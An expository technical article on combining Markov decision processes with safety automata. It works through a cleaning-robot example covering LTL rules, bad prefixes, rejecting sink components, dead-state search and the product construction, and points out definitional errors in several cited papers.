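# Products of Markov decision processes and safety automata, and the rejecting sinks that mark a run as unsafe

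## Markov decision processes, safety rules and automata

The product of a Markov decision process and a safety automaton is a mathematical model for deciding whether a system that acts under uncertainty, such as a robot or a trained software agent, follows a rule about the order of events. The Markov decision process describes what the system can do in each situation and how likely each outcome is. The automaton is a small finite machine that follows the run and records as much of the past as is needed to check the rule. In their product, a question about a whole history, such as whether the robot washed after it was in the dirty room, becomes a question about single states, and a run that breaks the rule enters a set of states it can never leave.

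Computer scientists worked out what a safety rule is in the 1970s and 1980s, while trying to prove programs correct. Markov decision processes come from planning and control. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from trial and error, later adopted the combination of the two, and *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) describes it as the standard approach to learning under a formal specification.

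### A robot and its environment

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and each action available there, a probability distribution over the next state. In *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2011) divide each step into two parts, the choice of an action and then the random selection of the next state from the distribution for that action. The process is called "Markov" because this distribution depends only on the current state and the chosen action.

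In a small example of these models, a robot starts in a hall and moves through a building with five places. Every journey ends in the kitchen, where the robot stays.

| State | Label | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | none | short | kitchen 0.9, dirty room 0.1 |
| Hall | none | long | wash station 1 |
| Hall | none | slide | chute 1 |
| Dirty room | d | back | hall 1 |
| Dirty room | d | rush | wash station 0.8, kitchen 0.2 |
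| Dirty room | d | slide | chute 1 |
| Wash station | w | only one | kitchen 1 |
| Chute | none | only one | kitchen 1 |
| Kitchen | k | only one | kitchen 1 |

The robot has one rule to obey: after the dirty room, it must not enter the kitchen before washing.

The table leaves open which action the robot takes. A policy settles that. In the most general form a policy looks at the whole history so far and returns an action, or a distribution over actions; a memoryless policy looks only at the current state. (The literature on verification also uses the words adversary, strategy and scheduler for the same thing.) Once the policy is fixed, only chance remains, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain, a model with transition probabilities and no choices. For a memoryless policy π, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, write the chain's probabilities as

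Pπ(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a),

which is the average of the action distributions, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin in the hall between "short" and "long", and always takes "rush" in the dirty room. From the hall it then reaches the kitchen with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, the dirty room with 0.05 and the wash station with 0.5. The path from hall to dirty room to kitchen has probability 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. Since no other path under this policy breaks the rule, the robot breaks it in one run out of a hundred.

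A policy that depends on history also induces a Markov chain, but the chain has infinitely many states because each state is a finite path. Forejt and colleagues show that the chain can be reduced to a finite one if the policy needs only finite memory.

### Labels, traces and bad prefixes

The robot's rule mentions only the dirty room, washing and the kitchen, not the hall or the chute, so it would make equal sense in another building. An MDP has a labelling function, which assigns to each state the set of basic facts true there, so that rules can be stated independently of the floor plan. The dirty room has the label {d}, the wash station {w} and the kitchen {k}, while the hall and the chute both have the empty label ∅. The trace of a run is the sequence of its labels. A run from the hall to the dirty room, then the wash station, then the kitchen has the trace ∅ {d} {w} {k}, which satisfies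 the rule. The trace ∅ {d} {k} violates it.

Runs are infinite in this theory, even when the robot stops. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treat a terminating program as repeating its final state forever, and the kitchen's single action does the same here.

They define a property as the set of infinite sequences that count as satisfactory. It is a safety property if every sequence outside the set goes wrong at some identifiable point, after which no continuation can put it right. In symbols, for every infinite sequence σ outside P, there is a length i such that the first i steps of σ, followed by any infinite sequence β, form a sequence that is also outside P. Their examples include first-come-first-served, a rule about order much like the robot's, where the bad event is serving a request while an earlier one is still waiting.

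*Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010) defines a bad prefix as a finite word x such that x followed by y violates the property for every infinite word y. Any finite extension of a bad prefix is therefore also bad. A bad prefix is minimal if no shorter beginning of it is bad. For the robot, ∅ {d} {k} is a minimal bad prefix. The longer word ∅ {d} {k} {w} is still bad, because washing afterwards does not undo the violation, but it is not minimal.

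The phrase "every infinite word" covers all sequences of labels, including those that the building makes impossible. A robot that has gone from the hall to the dirty room and down the chute has the trace ∅ {d} ∅. This is not a bad prefix, because an infinite word could continue it with {w}. But the chute leads only to the kitchen, so this robot is certain to break the rule. A robot that went from the dirty room back to the hall has the same trace and can still wash. The trace alone therefore determines whether a violation has occurred, but not whether one is now inevitable, which also depends on the building.

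### Rules that no finite run can refute

A robot required to "eventually reach the kitchen" might take "short", land in the dirty room, go back, and repeat this a thousand times without violating the requirement, because it could still reach the kitchen next. Alpern and Schneider call such a requirement a liveness property, meaning that every finite sequence has some infinite continuation that satisfies it. Only an infinite run can violate a liveness property, whereas a finite run is enough to violate a safety property (Baier and Katoen, 2008, *Principles of Model Checking*).

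A finite trace can show that a run has reached its goal. Once the trace contains {k}, the requirement holds whatever follows, and Kupferman and Vardi call such a beginning a good prefix. A monitor that watches a run step by step can therefore confirm "eventually reach the kitchen" but can never refute it. It can refute the robot's rule but never confirm it for good, since, judging by the labels alone, {d} and then {k} might always come next. No finite trace can confirm or refute a stronger liveness property, such as visiting a charging point infinitely often.

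Baier and Katoen point out that a system can satisfy a safety property by doing nothing. A robot that could stand in the hall for ever would be able to keep the rule that way, but the layout in the example prevents this. The robot can put off the kitchen only by taking "short", landing in the dirty room and going back, and the probability of doing that n times in a row is at most 0.1 to the power n. The robot therefore reaches the kitchen with probability 1 under every policy, and policies differ only in how it gets there and how long it takes.

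Many requirements combine safety and liveness. "Stay out of the kitchen until you have washed", in the usual technical sense of "until", forbids entering the kitchen before washing and also requires washing at some point. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety part contains every sequence whose finite beginnings can all be continued into sequences that satisfy the original property. The liveness part excludes the sequences that satisfy the safety part but not the original property. The robot's rule is purely a safety property, since it requires the robot to stay out of the kitchen if it has not washed but never requires it to wash.

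### Why the current state is not enough

The simplest safety rules, such as "never enter the dirty room", are conditions on single states. Baier and Katoen call these invariants, and checking one only requires searching the reachable states for a state that fails the condition. Their first example of a safety rule that this method cannot check is that a cash dispenser may pay out only after the customer has entered a correct PIN. The state in which the machine pays out looks the same whether or not the customer entered a correct PIN first.

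The robot's kitchen has the same problem. Take these two runs:

- hall, kitchen
- hall, dirty room, hall, kitchen

Both runs end in the kitchen, which they enter from the hall by the action "short". The first obeys the rule and the second breaks it, but no test of the final state or the final step can distinguish them.

The past matters for choosing actions as well as for judging them afterwards. With ordinary rewards, which depend only on the current state and action, the robot can ignore the past without doing worse. *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2020) cites the standard theorem that, with bounded rewards and finitely many actions, some memoryless policy is optimal. But *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) argues that the assumption behind such results is often inappropriate, especially for rewards, because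 people frequently care about how a state came about. Goodall and Belardinelli point out that, for safety rules more complex than invariants, a memoryless policy may miss the required level of safety, or may meet it only by acting worse than it needs to.

The robot example shows the second of these. Suppose the robot must never break the rule and should reach the kitchen in as few steps as possible. A memoryless policy must treat every visit to the hall alike. If it ever takes "short" there, the robot may land in the dirty room. From there, "rush" may lead straight to the kitchen, "slide" certainly ends with the robot unwashed in the kitchen, and "back" returns it to the hall, where it may take "short" again. So a memoryless policy with zero risk can never use "short", and it needs two steps. A policy with memory can take "short" at first and, if the robot lands in the dirty room, go back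 and take "long". This policy also has zero risk, and its expected number of steps is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3.

Forejt and colleagues define a finite-memory policy by a finite set of modes, a function that updates the mode at each step, and a function that picks an action from the mode and the current state. The better policy needs only two modes, "clean" and "unwashed". One could add the mode to the state description by hand, but for a longer rule it is less obvious what to remember. An automaton built from the rule supplies the modes systematically. Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2024) observe in *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* that pairing the automaton's state with the environment's state makes a history-dependent safety problem Markovian again.

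### Finite automata and strongly connected components

A deterministic finite automaton has five parts: a finite set of states Q, an initial state q₀, an alphabet Σ of possible inputs, a transition function δ that gives exactly one next state for each state and input, and a set F of accepting states. For rules about labels, each input is a set of basic facts. Three facts (d, w and k) give an alphabet of 2³ = 8 inputs, although only four of them occur in the robot's building. The automaton starts in q₀, reads the trace one label at a time and changes state according to δ. It accepts a finite trace if it finishes in a state in F.

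A two-state automaton can express the invariant "never enter the dirty room". It starts in an accepting state and stays there until it reads a label containing d. It then moves to a non-accepting state and stays there whatever labels follow. This is a safety automaton, one that rejects exactly when a bad prefix has occurred. Forejt and colleagues, like Goodall and Belardinelli, use the opposite convention, in which accepting states mark the bad prefixes and acceptance means failure. Swapping accepting and non-accepting states converts one into the other.

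A finite automaton can store only a bounded amount of information about the past, which limits the safety rules the method covers. Baier and Katoen describe a vending machine that must never have dispensed more drinks than it has received coins. This is a safety property because every violation shows in a finite trace, but no finite automaton can keep count of the surplus coins, which has no upper limit. A safety property is regular if a finite automaton can recognise its bad prefixes. The robot's rule is regular because the automaton only has to record whether the robot has washed since it was last in the dirty room.

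The last notion, from graph theory, is a strongly connected component of a directed graph, which is a maximal set of nodes that can all reach one another by following arrows. A node that lies on no cycle forms a component by itself. *Depth-First Search and Linear Graph Algorithms* (Tarjan, 1972) gives a method that finds all the components in time proportional to the number of nodes and arrows, so it is practical even for very large graphs.

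The building illustrates this if we draw an arrow from one place to another wherever some action leads there with positive probability. The hall and the dirty room form one component, because "short" may lead from the hall to the dirty room and "back" returns to the hall. The wash station, the chute and the kitchen are each a separate component. A run that leaves a component can never return to it, because places that can reach each other belong to the same component. The kitchen is the only component here that no arrow leaves. An automaton is also a directed graph, with an arrow for each transition, and the verdict on a run becomes final in the components that no arrow leaves.

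## Turning a safety rule into an automaton and finding its rejecting sinks

### From a sentence to three states

The robot's rule is still an English sentence. The labels d, w and k cover the three facts it mentions, but it leaves some cases open. If the kitchen had a basin, it would be unclear whether a robot that washes on the same step it enters the kitchen breaks the rule. If one room were both the dirty room and the kitchen, it would be unclear whether entering it is already a violation. Neither case occurs in the building, but the automaton needs a transition for each of the eight combinations of d, w and k, so whoever builds it has to decide both cases.

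The usual way to make such decisions explicit is linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for describing infinite traces. Hasanbeig and colleagues build its formulas from basic facts, "and", "not" and two temporal operators. The formula ○φ ("next") holds at a position in the trace if φ holds at the following position. The formula φ U ψ ("until") holds if ψ holds now or later and φ holds at every position before that. Two abbreviations follow: ◇φ = true U φ ("eventually") and □φ = ¬◇¬φ ("always"). The robot's rule also needs the weak until, φ W ψ = (φ U ψ) ∨ □φ, which allows ψ never to happen. The rule is then

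□(d → (¬k W w)).

Whenever the robot is in the dirty room, it must stay out of the kitchen until it washes, or forever if it never washes. With U in place of W, the formula would also require the robot to wash after each visit to the dirty room, and it would no longer be a safety property. The robot may wash on the same step that it enters the kitchen, because ¬k W w holds wherever w holds. A step labelled {d, k}, where the robot is in a dirty kitchen and does not wash, violates the formula immediately.

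The formula can be turned into an automaton by working out, after each label, what the rest of the trace must still satisfy. *LTL to Deterministic Emerson-Lei Automata* (2017) builds automata for safety formulas in this way. If φ is the robot's rule, then after the label ∅ the rest of the trace must satisfy φ again. After {d}, it must satisfy both φ and ¬k W w. From there, {w} leads back to φ, another {d} changes nothing, and {k} leaves the formula "false", which no trace satisfies. No other formulas arise, so these three are the states of the automaton.

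| State | Remaining formula | ∅ | {d} | {k} | {d, k} | any label with w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0, clean (initial, accepting) | φ | q0 | q1 | q0 | q2 | q0 |
| q1, dirty (accepting) | φ ∧ (¬k W w) | q1 | q1 | q2 | q2 | q0 |
| q2, violated | false | q2 | q2 | q2 | q2 | q2 |

On the trace ∅ {d} {k}, the automaton starts in q0 and moves to q0, then q1, then q2. No later label takes it out of q2. Most translations of safety formulas produce a single rejecting sink like q2.

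The table has exactly one entry for each state and label, so the automaton is deterministic and complete. A nondeterministic automaton may have several next states for the same label, and it accepts if at least one of its possible runs does. In a random environment, which next state leads to acceptance may depend on chance outcomes that have not happened yet, so the standard product with an MDP uses a deterministic automaton. The subset construction makes a nondeterministic automaton on finite traces deterministic by tracking the set of states it could be in.

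For short rules, drawing the states directly is often easier. Omi and colleagues do this by hand for a grid world modelled on the game Minecraft. In one of their automata, lava is unsafe until the agent has collected wood and taken it to a workbench, where it could build a bridge. An edge marked "else" takes every label that no other edge from the same state takes, and an edge marked "true" takes any label, so no transition is missing.

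### Two opposite conventions for acceptance

In the table above, acceptance means that the run is still safe. Under the opposite convention, which Goodall and Belardinelli follow, q2 would be the only accepting state. Either convention works, but a program that expects one and receives an automaton written in the other will label every safe finite trace unsafe and every unsafe one safe.

The effect on the computed risk depends on the direction of the mistake. Take the policy that tosses a coin in the hall and breaks the rule with probability 0.01. If a program treats accepting states as unsafe and receives the table unchanged, it counts q0 as a violation. Every run is then unsafe from its first step and the computed risk is 1, which is easy to notice. The opposite mistake is harder to notice. If a program looks for states from which acceptance is impossible but receives an automaton that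 accepts bad prefixes, it finds none, because q0 and q1 can both reach q2. It then reports a risk of 0 for every policy. Running one trace known to be safe and one known to be unsafe through the automaton exposes both mistakes.

Swapping accepting and non-accepting states converts one convention into the other only if the automaton is deterministic and complete. If a transition is missing, the run stops and the automaton does not accept, before or after the swap. The run therefore counts as a violation when acceptance means safety, but as safe when acceptance means violation.

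An indexing error can also change the verdict. A run over n labels passes through n + 1 states, counting the initial one, and the verdict should depend on the last state. The acceptance condition printed by Omi and colleagues stops one state earlier, so it ignores the last label. For the trace ∅ {d} {k}, that earlier state is q1, which is accepting, so the condition accepts a trace that breaks the rule. Their definition of the product avoids this error because the automaton reads the label of each new state as the agent arrives.

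### A countdown for deadlines

Many rules contain a deadline, such as "respond within K steps of a trigger". Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *PROBGUARD*, describe a monitor for driving software and household agents, and give a general automaton for these rules. It has a state "idle", the states wait(K), wait(K−1) and so on down to wait(0), and an absorbing state "viol", which makes K + 3 states. Its transitions are:

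- In idle, a trigger without a response leads to wait(K).
- In any waiting state, a response leads back to idle.
- In wait(i) with i > 0, a label without a response leads to wait(i−1).
- In wait(0), a label without a response leads to viol.

A second trigger during the countdown changes nothing, because a response in time for the first trigger is also in time for the later ones. The automaton therefore only has to track the earliest deadline.

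One example is a traffic law. Once the light is green and no vehicle or pedestrian with priority is ahead, the car must start within 100 control cycles of 0.1 seconds each. The required response is the fact "speed above 0.5". The automaton for this rule has 103 states.

The countdown allows one step too many. The automaton is in wait(K) after reading the trigger and in wait(0) after K further labels without a response. It still returns to idle if the response comes on the next label, at step K + 1. An extra tenth of a second hardly matters when the limit is ten seconds, but another of their rules gives a car close to a red light two cycles to stop, and the automaton allows three. An exact version leaves out wait(0) and goes from wait(1) to viol if the next label has no response, which gives K + 2 states. This matches the 32 states that Goodall and Belardinelli list for a rule in a submarine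 game, where the player must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver.

Suppose the robot must wash within two steps of visiting the dirty room. After its first visit, it goes back to the hall, takes "short" again, lands in the dirty room again and then reaches the wash station. Its labels from the first visit on are {d} ∅ {d} {w}, so it washes three steps after that visit. The exact automaton reaches viol on the second {d}, but the version with wait(0) accepts the trace.

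### How large the automaton can become

Changing "within K steps" to "exactly K steps" can make the automaton much larger. If the robot must wash *exactly* K steps after every visit to the dirty room, each visit sets its own deadline, so the automaton must record which of the last K labels contained d. There are 2^K possibilities. For K = 10, counting the violation state, the rule with "within" needs 12 states and the rule with "exactly" needs 1,025.

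Kupferman and Vardi bound the worst-case size of an automaton that accepts exactly the bad prefixes of a safety formula of length n. The automaton needs at most 2^(2^O(n)) states, and for some formulas at least 2^(2^Ω(√n)), where O(n) means at most a constant times n and Ω(√n) means at least a constant times √n. The upper bound comes from translating the formula into a nondeterministic automaton on infinite traces and then applying the subset construction, both of which are exponential steps.

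The double-exponential lower bound on the automaton's size uses strings of bits that contain a marker. The rule is, roughly, that the n bits after the first marker must form a word that has not appeared before it. If all 2^n words have already appeared when the marker comes, no continuation can satisfy the rule, so the string is already a bad prefix. An automaton that recognises these bad prefixes must record the set of words seen so far, and there are 2^(2^n) such sets. For n = 5 that is 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, while the length of the formula grows only with the square of n. Allowing nondeterminism does not avoid this blow-up. *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) proves that the double exponential is also unavoidable for a related class of automata, built from LTL formulas on finite traces.

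The automaton can be smaller if it may report some violations late. Kupferman and Vardi call an automaton "fine" if it accepts at least one bad prefix of every violating trace, though perhaps not the shortest. Kupferman and Lampert prove in *On the Construction of Fine Automata for Safety Properties* that every safety formula has a fine automaton of at most exponential size. Late reports don't change the probability of violation over an infinite run, but they may not arrive in time for a component that is supposed to block the action. These smaller automata are also nondeterministic, and making them deterministic for use with an MDP can add back the second exponential.

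The rules in published experiments are usually far from this limit. The automata that Goodall and Belardinelli use have between 2 and 32 states.

### A missing condition in the definition of a rejecting sink

To penalise a violation during training, a program must identify the automaton states from which the rule can no longer be satisfied. The table shows that q2 is this state for the robot, but for larger automata the program needs a definition to find such states.

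Omi and colleagues define a rejecting sink component as a strongly connected set of states that contains no accepting state and is not part of any larger strongly connected set. Hasanbeig and colleagues had earlier defined a non-accepting sink component in nearly the same way. Both groups state that a run that enters such a component can never satisfy the specification. That does not follow, because neither definition rules out transitions out of the component.

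The requirement "eventually wash" is a counterexample. Its automaton has two states, "waiting" and "done". It starts in "waiting", stays there until it reads a label containing w, then moves to the accepting state "done" and remains there. The state "waiting" is strongly connected because of its loop, it is not accepting, and no larger strongly connected set contains it because "done" never leads back. So it meets all three conditions, even though a robot in this state can still satisfy the requirement by washing. Omi and colleagues count a trace as unsafe if its run visits a rejecting sink component at any point. Every run starts in "waiting", so every trace would be unsafe, including those in which the robot washes at once.

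The definition of Hasanbeig and colleagues has the same problem on a larger scale. Their automata have two parts, and every run starts in the first. All accepting states lie in the second, and no transition leads back. The component of the initial state therefore never contains an accepting state, so by the definition as printed, every run begins in a sink. Their remark about what happens after a run enters a sink shows that they meant something narrower.

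The omission is harmless for a correct safety automaton, because its non-accepting states are exactly those it reaches by bad prefixes, and every extension of a bad prefix is bad. The omission causes problems when someone adds a goal to the rule, such as "and wash at least once", because the automaton then has non-accepting states from which it can still reach an accepting state.

The repair is one more condition. A non-empty set C of automaton states is a rejecting sink component if

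1. every state in C can reach every other state in C,
2. C contains no accepting state, and
3. δ(q, a) is in C for every state q in C and every label a.

The third condition keeps a run inside C once it has entered, and the second condition then rules out acceptance. The third condition also makes it redundant to require that C be as large as possible, because a larger strongly connected set would need a path out of C.

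### Dead states outside every sink

Under the repaired definition, a run that could still succeed never counts as unsafe, but the definition can miss violations. Suppose the automaton must also record whether the robot has washed since it broke the rule. Two states, v1 and v2, then replace q2. The automaton enters v1 at the violation, remains there until it reads a label with w, and then moves to v2 and stays there. Neither state is accepting, and neither can reach q0 or q1. But only v2 forms a rejecting sink component, because a transition leads out of v1.

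In the robot's building, a robot that breaks the rule stays in the kitchen forever with the label {k}, so the automaton never leaves v1. A program that counts only entries into rejecting sink components would therefore compute a risk of 0 for the coin-tossing policy. The true risk is still 0.01, because the extra bookkeeping doesn't change the rule.

What the program should look for are dead states, from which no continuation is accepted, not even the empty one. A backward search finds them all:

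1. Mark every accepting state as live.
2. Mark every state that has a transition to a live state as live.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes. The unmarked states are dead.

The search needs to check each transition only once, so it runs in time proportional to the size of the automaton. The table compares the search with the two definitions.

| Automaton | Definition as printed | Repaired definition | Backward search |
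|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's rule | q2 | q2 | q2 |
| "Eventually wash" | waiting | none | none |
| Robot's rule with v1 and v2 | v1, v2 | v2 | v1, v2 |

This pattern holds in general. A dead state cannot share a component with an accepting state, so the printed definition covers every dead state, along with some live ones. The repaired definition covers only dead states, but may not cover all of them.

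Dead states, like bad prefixes, do not depend on the building, so the automaton is still in the live state q1 when an unwashed robot is in the chute.

### Automata on infinite traces

Hasanbeig and colleagues use automata that read infinite traces, because their specifications include goals that cannot be judged from any finite trace. The basic type is the Büchi automaton, which accepts a trace if its run visits accepting states infinitely often. One visit to an accepting state is no longer enough, so the backward search must start from accepting states that lie on a cycle. Tarjan's algorithm for strongly connected components finds these states, and every state that cannot reach one of them is dead.

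This search has a second use for safety properties. If a deterministic Büchi automaton recognises a safety property, Kupferman and Vardi turn it into an automaton on finite traces by making exactly the dead states accepting. The new automaton accepts the bad prefixes and detects each violation as early as possible.

Other acceptance conditions change the starting points of the search again. The automata of Hasanbeig and colleagues have several accepting sets, and an accepting run must visit each of them infinitely often. A component that no transition leaves is therefore rejecting if it contains no states from one of the sets, even if it contains states from all the others. They write that a sink "does not include all accepting sets", which could mean that it misses at least one set or that it misses all of them.

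A Rabin automaton has pairs of sets (E, F) and accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits E only finitely often and F infinitely often. A component can contain states from F and still be rejecting, because every cycle through F may also pass through E. For each pair, the search removes the states in E, looks for cycles through F among the remaining states, and then works backwards from these cycles through the whole automaton.

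### Errors in the rule and how they show

An automaton can be a correct translation of a formula that does not express the intended rule. Some of these errors in the formula show up in the automaton's set of dead states.

If the initial state is dead, no trace satisfies the rule and every policy has a risk of 1. Contradictions between rules often have a less obvious effect. Suppose one person requires the robot to be at the wash station exactly two steps after the dirty room, and another forbids washing during the two steps after it. Any trace that never visits the dirty room (d) satisfies both rules, so the safe language is not empty, but together the rules forbid the dirty room. Kupferman and Vardi give a similar compact example, □(p ∨ (○q ∧ ○¬q)), which is a complicated way of writing □p. They point out that a trace violating such a formula does not explain the violation to the user, who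 sees only that p was false. In the robot's case, the automaton enters a dead state on {d}, which is a clue that the rules conflict.

The opposite error is a formula that no trace can violate. Goodall and Belardinelli describe a rule for a grid world in which an agent that reaches a cell of type B must stay there for one more step. They print it as (¬B ∧ ○B) → ○B, which is true of every trace because the conclusion already appears in the premise. An automaton built from this formula would have no dead state, which is a warning sign for anything meant as a safety rule. The formula □((¬B ∧ ○B) → ○○B) matches the description. Its automaton has four states, the number they list, so the slip is probably in the printed formula and not in the automaton they used. Another of their rules requires an agent that has reached B to reach a cell of type M and remain there for two steps, all within ten steps.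 The printed formula contains M → ○M where it needs M ∧ ○M, and any step outside M satisfies that implication.

A missing dead state can also mean that the rule is not a safety property. The formula □(d → ◇w), "after the dirty room, eventually wash", has a Büchi automaton with two states, "nothing owed" and "washing owed", and each can reach the other. A robot that takes "short" in the hall and "slide" in the dirty room breaks this rule with probability 0.1, but no finite trace proves the violation, and a search for dead states finds none. To test whether a rule is a safety property, one can remove the dead states, make all the others accepting, and check whether the automaton accepts more traces than before. Here it does, since it now accepts a trace with {d} and no washing. According to Kupferman and Vardi, deciding whether a rule is a safety property takes linear time for a deterministic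 Büchi automaton but is PSPACE-complete for an LTL formula, so no efficient general method is known. Often the simplest fix is to add a deadline, which turns the requirement into a countdown.

Inspecting the automaton does not reveal that the labels are too coarse. Suppose the designer had provided labels for washing and for the kitchen but none for the dirty room. The run from the hall through the dirty room to the kitchen would have the trace ∅ ∅ {k}, and so would the harmless run from the hall through the chute to the kitchen. An automaton of any size must accept both or reject both, so it either misses the violation or rejects the harmless run. The designer can find this error before building the automaton by looking for two runs that have the same trace but should get different verdicts. Only a further label, here d, can separate them.

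## Building the product of the environment and the automaton

The product combines the robot's position and the automaton's state into one state, because both are needed to tell whether the robot can still obey its rule.

### Paired states and the transition rule

Take an MDP with initial state s₀, transition probabilities P and labelling function L, and a deterministic, complete safety automaton with initial state q0 and transition function δ. Baier, Größer and Ciesinski (2009), in *Model Checking Linear-Time Properties of Probabilistic Systems*, define the product as an MDP with these parts:

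- Its states are the pairs (s, q) of an environment state and an automaton state.
- Its initial state is (s₀, δ(q0, L(s₀))), so the automaton has already read the label of the first state.
- The actions in (s, q) are the actions available in s.
- The probability of moving from (s, q) to (s′, q′) under action a is P(s′ | s, a) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

Under the last rule, the environment moves first, at random, and the automaton then reads the label of the new state. Each s′ has exactly one matching q′, so the probabilities still add up to 1. The rule applies only if each state has a fixed label, so random labels require a different rule.

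A pair is *violated* if its automaton state is rejecting. Once a run reaches a violated pair, every later pair is also violated, because the automaton never leaves its rejecting states.

### The robot's product

The robot can be in five places and the automaton has three states, which gives 15 pairs. Only eight of them are reachable from (hall, q0).

| Pair | Action | Next pair |
|---|---|---|
| (hall, q0), initial | short | (kitchen, q0) 0.9, (dirty room, q1) 0.1 |
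| (hall, q0) | long | (wash station, q0) 1 |
| (hall, q0) | slide | (chute, q0) 1 |
| (hall, q1) | short | (kitchen, q2) 0.9, (dirty room, q1) 0.1 |
| (hall, q1) | long | (wash station, q0) 1 |
| (hall, q1) | slide | (chute, q1) 1 |
| (dirty room, q1) | back | (hall, q1) 1 |
| (dirty room, q1) | rush | (wash station, q0) 0.8, (kitchen, q2) 0.2 |
| (dirty room, q1) | slide | (chute, q1) 1 |
| (wash station, q0) | only one | (kitchen, q0) 1 |
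| (chute, q0) | only one | (kitchen, q0) 1 |
| (chute, q1) | only one | (kitchen, q2) 1 |
| (kitchen, q0) | only one | (kitchen, q0) 1 |
| (kitchen, q2) | only one | (kitchen, q2) 1 |

Three of the missing pairs, (dirty room, q0), (wash station, q1) and (kitchen, q1), cannot occur because no transition on the place's label ends in the paired automaton state. The other four combine q2 with a place other than the kitchen. They are missing because, with this floor plan, the robot can break the rule only by entering the kitchen and never leaves it afterwards.

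The runs "hall, kitchen" and "hall, dirty room, hall, kitchen" both end with a step from the hall to the kitchen, but the first ends in the product state (kitchen, q0) and the second in (kitchen, q2). The product also distinguishes (hall, q1) from (chute, q1), because two robots with the same trace ∅ {d} ∅ can be in different places, one in the hall and the other in the chute.

### Reading the wrong label

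Published definitions of the product differ in which label the automaton reads, and two of the variants need care.

One variant, printed by Hasanbeig and colleagues, starts in (s₀, q0) and then reads the label of each state entered, so the automaton never reads the initial label. The omission has no effect when the robot starts in the hall, as it normally does, because the empty label leaves the automaton in q0. If the robot starts in the dirty room and takes "slide", it is certain to break the rule, yet the faulty product moves from (dirty room, q0) to (chute, q0) and (kitchen, q0), with a computed risk of 0. The example specification that Hasanbeig and colleagues use for their product begins by requiring a fact *a* to hold in the first state, but under the printed definition the automaton would check for *a* in the second state.

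Goodall and Belardinelli likewise list initial pairs without reading the first label, but their formula for the safety probability starts from the correct pair.

The other variant also starts in (s₀, q0) but reads the label of the state being left. *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (Sadigh, Kim and colleagues, 2014) and *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues) both use it. The automaton reads every label, but one step late, which doesn't change the probability of violation over an infinite run. The robot's product then has 11 reachable pairs instead of eight because, for example, the robot can be in the dirty room before the automaton has read {d}.

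The delay matters when a run stops, and many training programs end an episode when the robot reaches its goal. If the episode ends on arrival in the kitchen, the automaton never reads {k}, and the computed risk of the policy that tosses a coin in the hall is 0 instead of 0.01. A program that uses this variant has to let the run continue for one more step or read the final label separately.

Mixing the two conventions causes a different error. If the program reads the initial label at the start and again when the robot leaves the initial state, the automaton receives that label twice. The repetition does not affect the check of the robot's rule, but a countdown that begins in the first state loses a step, so the automaton may report a violation that did not happen.

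### Why the probability of violation carries over

With the correct transition rule, the probability that the robot breaks its rule equals the probability that the product reaches a violated pair. Baier and Katoen's textbook contains this result, and Goodall and Belardinelli prove it for a fixed policy.

1. *Every environment run has exactly one product run.* For a run s₀ s₁ s₂ …, let p₀ = δ(q0, L(s₀)) and pᵢ = δ(pᵢ₋₁, L(sᵢ)) for i ≥ 1. Because the automaton is deterministic and complete, these equations have exactly one solution, and the product run is (s₀, p₀)(s₁, p₁)(s₂, p₂) …. Deleting the automaton states gives back the original run.
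2. *The two runs have the same probability.* Given a policy for the environment, let the product policy delete the automaton states from its history and then choose as the original policy would. Each product step has the same probability as the environment step it copies, so every finite path has the same probability in both models. The probabilities of finite paths determine the probabilities of all the events in question about infinite runs.
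3. *The two runs get the same verdict.* The automaton is in pᵢ after reading L(s₀) … L(sᵢ), and pᵢ is rejecting exactly when that trace is a bad prefix. A run therefore breaks the rule exactly when its product run enters a violated pair.

In symbols, for every policy π,

Prπ(the run breaks the rule) = Prπ(the product run reaches a violated pair).

The practical gain is that a question about histories becomes a reachability question, for which there are standard methods. Katoen (2011), in *Verifying Linear-Time Properties*, contrasts it with the direct approach, which adds up the probabilities of all the shortest violating paths. There may be infinitely many of these. Suppose the robot always takes "short" in the hall and "back" in the dirty room. It can break the rule after one visit to the dirty room, or two, or any larger number, and the direct sum is

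0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ × 0.9 + … = 0.1.

In the product, let x be the probability of reaching (kitchen, q2) from (hall, q1). The robot either enters the kitchen at once or returns to (hall, q1) through the dirty room, so x = 0.9 + 0.1x, which gives x = 1. From (hall, q0) it reaches the dirty room with probability 0.1, so the risk is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. For larger models, writing one such equation per pair gives a system of linear equations.

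A similar reduction works for specifications that also contain goals. Baier and colleagues replace the violated pairs with accepting end components. An end component is a set of pairs, with some of their actions, in which a policy can remain forever and still move from any pair to any other. It is accepting if visiting all of its pairs infinitely often satisfies the automaton's acceptance condition. The maximum probability of satisfying the specification equals the maximum probability of reaching such a component.

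### Memory in the product

A memoryless policy on the product chooses an action based on the current pair (s, q). In the environment, this is a finite-memory policy whose modes are the automaton states. The policy from the first section, with its modes "clean" and "unwashed", becomes three entries: "short" in (hall, q0), "back" in (dirty room, q1) and "long" in (hall, q1).

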